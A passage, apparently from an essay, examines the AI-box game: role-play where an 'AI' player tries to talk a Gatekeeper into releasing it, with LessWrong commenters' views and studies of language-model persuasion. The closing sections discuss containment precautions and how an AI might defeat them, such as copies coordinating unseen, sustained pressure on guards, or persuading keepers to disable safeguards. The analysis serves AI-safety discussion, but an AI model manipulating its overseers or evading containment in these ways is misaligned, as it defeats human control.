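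The claim also doesn't apply to every confident Gatekeeper. Someone who plans to refuse whatever he hears doesn't need to predict which arguments will seem good to him, only whether he will stick to the plan. The anonymous Gatekeeper concluded that the skills this takes have little to do with most forms of intelligence. He thought that most people play to prove that nobody can outsmart them, and so mistakenly prepare for a contest of intelligence.

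### A different trigger for each person

Tuxedage denies that there is an easy universal trigger, which fits his own record, since he put great effort into each game and still lost half of them. One commenter under his second post had more faith in general techniques, saying that a skilled hypnotist can influence people in ways that even a knowledgeable audience fails to notice, and that a reader of the log might not see how it happened. Others asked for a mechanism and evidence, and one pointed out that most serious psychologists regard neuro-linguistic programming, the school of hypnosis-like techniques the commenter was drawing on, as discredited. The first commenter replied that getting a technique to work is much easier than proving scientifically that it works. That may be true, but it gives a sceptic no reason to believe that these techniques work.

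In the positive half of the claim, Tuxedage says only that a personal trigger may exist, which doesn't show that any particular person has one. A more useful version is that an AI player does better by tailoring arguments to the Gatekeeper. Experiments can test that, at least for ordinary persuasion.

### Emotion and logic

The games provide some support for the third claim. MixedNuts prepared for a battle of wits and found that he had prepared for the wrong thing. But SoundLogic faced a mixture of logical arguments, pleading and emotional pressure, and the public can't tell which made him give in.

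The anonymous Gatekeeper's account suggests that emotion and logic worked together. If he is right, Tuxedage's arguments still mattered, but the Gatekeeper could have ignored them if the exploit hadn't made him personally invested.

The two are also hard to separate in the game that pinkgothic won. The claim that isolating a thinking being is cruel appeals to sympathy, but it is also a moral reason to release the AI. A Gatekeeper who accepts it may be responding to both.

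Several commenters doubted that text in a fictional role-play could have a strong emotional effect. One was baffled that words in a chat window could take such a toll, and asked what the players could be saying to each other. Another replied that a novel had once left them seriously depressed, but still had trouble imagining how anyone could do the same in two hours to someone on guard against it.

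In the discussion of the September losses, a commenter recounted an experiment described by a psychology professor. Volunteers played a virtual game of catch with two strangers, who were working for the researcher and gradually stopped throwing them the ball. The volunteers found this very upsetting, although nothing depended on the game. The example shows that a trivial interaction on a screen can hurt, even between strangers, but not that the hurt would make somebody break a promise to himself, which is what the AI player needs.

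### Experiments on tailoring and information

Researchers have since tested related claims on far more people than ever played the AI-box game. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to short online debates against either another person or OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Some opponents received personal data about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. The researchers measured participants' agreement with the debate proposition before and after the debate.

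GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent had 81% higher odds of increasing that opponent's agreement than a human debater without the data, though the 95% confidence interval was wide (26% to 161%). Without the data, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over humans. This supports tailoring, but human debaters gained no clear benefit from the same data. Tuxedage was a human player, so the GPT-4 result may not apply to him. The human result may not apply either, because he spent hours studying one opponent, while these debaters had a few demographic facts and very little time to use them.

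A much larger project found that personalization mattered little. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, and a model then talked with them to try to change their minds. Personalizing the conversation shifted agreement by less than one extra point, on average, on a 100-point scale.

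Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence had a much larger effect, making them about 27% more persuasive than models with only a basic instruction to persuade. It also worked better than telling them to use storytelling or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal experiences. Those two methods are closer to the emotional appeals that Tuxedage preferred, so the result goes against his third claim for ordinary political opinions.

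It fits another part of his advice better. The most persuasive models packed their messages with checkable claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A participant facing a rapid supply of claims, some of them false, is somewhat like a Gatekeeper playing "logical speed chess". The messages may therefore have persuaded people partly through the amount of apparent evidence rather than the quality of the reasoning.

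These experiments measured changes of opinion in participants who hadn't promised to keep their original views and weren't paid to resist. A participant could move ten points towards a proposition and still reject it, whereas the Gatekeeper loses only if he lets the AI out, which he can refuse to do even when fully convinced. So information could be the best way to change opinions while emotion remains the best way to break someone's resolve. The experiments make Tuxedage's second and third claims less plausible as general rules about persuasion, but they don't test those claims in the situation he was writing about.

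### Whether the losing Gatekeepers wanted to win

A Gatekeeper who had released the AI in one of Yudkowsky's games for higher stakes doubted that the game tests a Gatekeeper's resolve at all. He had planned not to care about the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone who had a meaningful reason outside the game to win, such as money or status, and that this explained why Yudkowsky lost the next two games.

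A commenter under Tuxedage's report of his September losses similarly objected that the AI can win only against someone willing to role-play, and that any Gatekeeper who lost, or found it hard to win, had played badly. Tuxedage answered that both of his recent opponents had meant to win, and that the second had meant to be as ruthless as possible. But he admitted in the same reply that he had lost both games, so they are consistent with the objection.

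SoundLogic is a better counterexample. By Tuxedage's account he wanted to win, and losing cost him $40. But he also said he was playing to find out how he would respond to the arguments, and Yudkowsky's losing Gatekeeper had a very similar motive. A curious player has a reason to keep listening and to let the arguments affect him, even if he would prefer to win. One commenter suggested that SoundLogic had conceded out of respect for good play. SoundLogic's description of the manipulation makes this unlikely, but $40 is a small loss for someone who later said the experience was worth it.

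The commenter who blamed bad play proposed a test in which he would be the Gatekeeper, no money would be at stake, and the players would publish the log if he won. Tuxedage declined, objecting that the commenter was treating a method as either certain to work or worthless, when luck played a large part in Tuxedage's games. This is a reasonable answer, because one defeat would not have shown that his methods never work, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

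A bet on the outcome doesn't necessarily make the game more realistic. One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's Gatekeeper hadn't taken his role seriously, since a character guarding a dangerous AI has a great deal at stake. Another replied that a bet gives the player a reason to refuse that has nothing to do with the fictional world, so the game is most realistic without one, if the Gatekeeper can pretend well enough. The Gatekeeper himself agreed that a real guard would have stronger reasons to refuse, but said the guard would also have real reasons to open the box.

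### Whether LessWrong readers are unusually easy to persuade

Some commenters thought the game exploited a weakness of the people who play it. One argued that an AI player could present a few carefully chosen consequences, such as enormous numbers of simulated minds, and leave out the rest. A typical LessWrong reader would multiply each consequence by its probability, add up the results, mistake that partial sum for the full expected value of the decision, and let the AI out. A reasonable person without that training would ignore the argument.

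Another commenter replied that ordinary people would be open to different arguments, such as that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison a being that has done nothing wrong. This agrees with Tuxedage's second claim, since an argument that fails on one audience may work on another.

Another sceptic suspected that AI players use threats about a coming superintelligence, and doubted that these would work on someone who thought superintelligence unlikely. The anonymous Gatekeeper is some evidence against this, since he came close to losing even though he put the chance of artificial general intelligence this century at only 5% to 10%. However, he had paid for a game about AI, so he was not an average member of the public.

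The simplest objection is that a gatekeeper can win just by being stubborn. One commenter proposed a variant of the game in which the player must persuade a hostile two-year-old to eat vegetables, and Tuxedage said he would lose it. A second commenter liked the analogy because a small child is far less intelligent than an adult and can still resist every argument. He or she wondered whether LessWrong readers lose because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously".

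A commenter in the same discussion remembered a series of games against people from outside LessWrong. Everyone released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian woman, who thought AI research was immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The commenter called this memory extremely fallible, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, it also suggests that outsiders can lose, and that refusing to engage is a better defence than being an outsider.

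A Gatekeeper who keeps refusing will win, but people disagree about how many Gatekeepers would keep refusing. Commenters who have never played tend to assume that they themselves would. SoundLogic had refused in every game he played before he faced Tuxedage.

### SoundLogic's change of mind

Readers asked SoundLogic whether he stood by his decision to release the AI. At first he wasn't sure, and said he would be more interested in how he felt a week later. He eventually wrote, "After a fair bit of thought, I don't." He didn't think the decision was purely spur-of-the-moment, because the state of mind had lasted quite a while. He suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase".

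This is probably the most useful testimony about what happened to SoundLogic. Tuxedage had put him into a temporary state in which releasing the AI seemed acceptable, without giving him a lasting reason to believe that release was right. This is enough in the game, since the Gatekeeper has to say the words only once. It would also be enough with a real box if one guard could open it immediately, but if the guard had to wait a week, the state might pass.

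The Gatekeeper who lost to Yudkowsky continued to support boxing as a cheap and possibly helpful precaution, especially for systems only modestly more intelligent than people. He regarded the game as only a small piece of evidence.

### How a real AI's position would differ

Real guards could take advantage of that delay. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* said he would answer many of a real AI's proposals by thinking about them overnight and asking other intelligent people, neither of which the game allows.

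One commenter under Tuxedage's second post turned the point into a set of precautions. The AI's keepers could schedule breaks and impose a delay before the Gatekeeper can choose to release it. They could require several Gatekeepers to agree, and hide some of them from the AI. A hidden Gatekeeper would read the transcript without talking to the AI, so the AI would have no chance to study his personality. Other people reading the transcript could look for lies or signs that the first Gatekeeper had stopped thinking clearly, and have him replaced. The keepers could also run separate copies of the AI with no shared memory and compare what the copies told different people.

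These measures would weaken much of what Tuxedage recommends. An isolated AI would know only what its keepers had let it know, so it could not research its Gatekeeper the way Tuxedage could research SoundLogic before the game. He could also press on before the Gatekeeper had time to think, but someone reading the transcript could take as long as they needed.

Other commenters doubted the measures would be enough. One thought a mind better than Tuxedage's could keep up the feeling of a rapid attack across breaks, and said they had accidentally irritated people this way with days between conversations. Another suggested that copies of the AI could coordinate without communicating, by working out what the others would say. A defender of the precautions replied that this would be considerably harder than the ordinary game, because each copy would need a strategy that worked without knowing what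 the guards had already heard.

They also disagreed about how much the AI could learn about a particular guard. The defender argued that a person's typed messages contain little information, and that the keepers could remove some of it and add false details. One commenter replied that this might not matter, expecting differences between individuals to contribute "virtually nothing" to a superintelligence's best techniques for persuading a trained, competent human. If so, Tuxedage's second claim reflects the limits of human persuaders, and he needs a trigger particular to each Gatekeeper because he isn't clever enough to find one that works on everybody. An AI-box game between two people can't test whether a superintelligence could find one.

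Several participants thought the discussion was a distraction because people should prove that an AI is friendly before running it. One compared designing a better box to choosing a chain for a bear that nobody should keep in the house. Others answered that a careful driver still wears a seatbelt. A more cautious commenter wanted both the proof and the precautions, but worried that talking about precautions would make people less serious about the proof.

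Commenters disagreed about what an occasional AI win implies. One argued that if an AI has a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other security measure can make the box more than 99% safe, because the AI can persuade the guards to switch the other measures off. A Gatekeeper who had lost to Yudkowsky replied that the keepers can make the AI less likely to try, for instance by punishing failed attempts or rewarding it for not trying. When the first commenter pointed out that people attempt nearly hopeless escapes from prison camps if staying is bad enough, the Gatekeeper suggested making staying fairly good for the AI.
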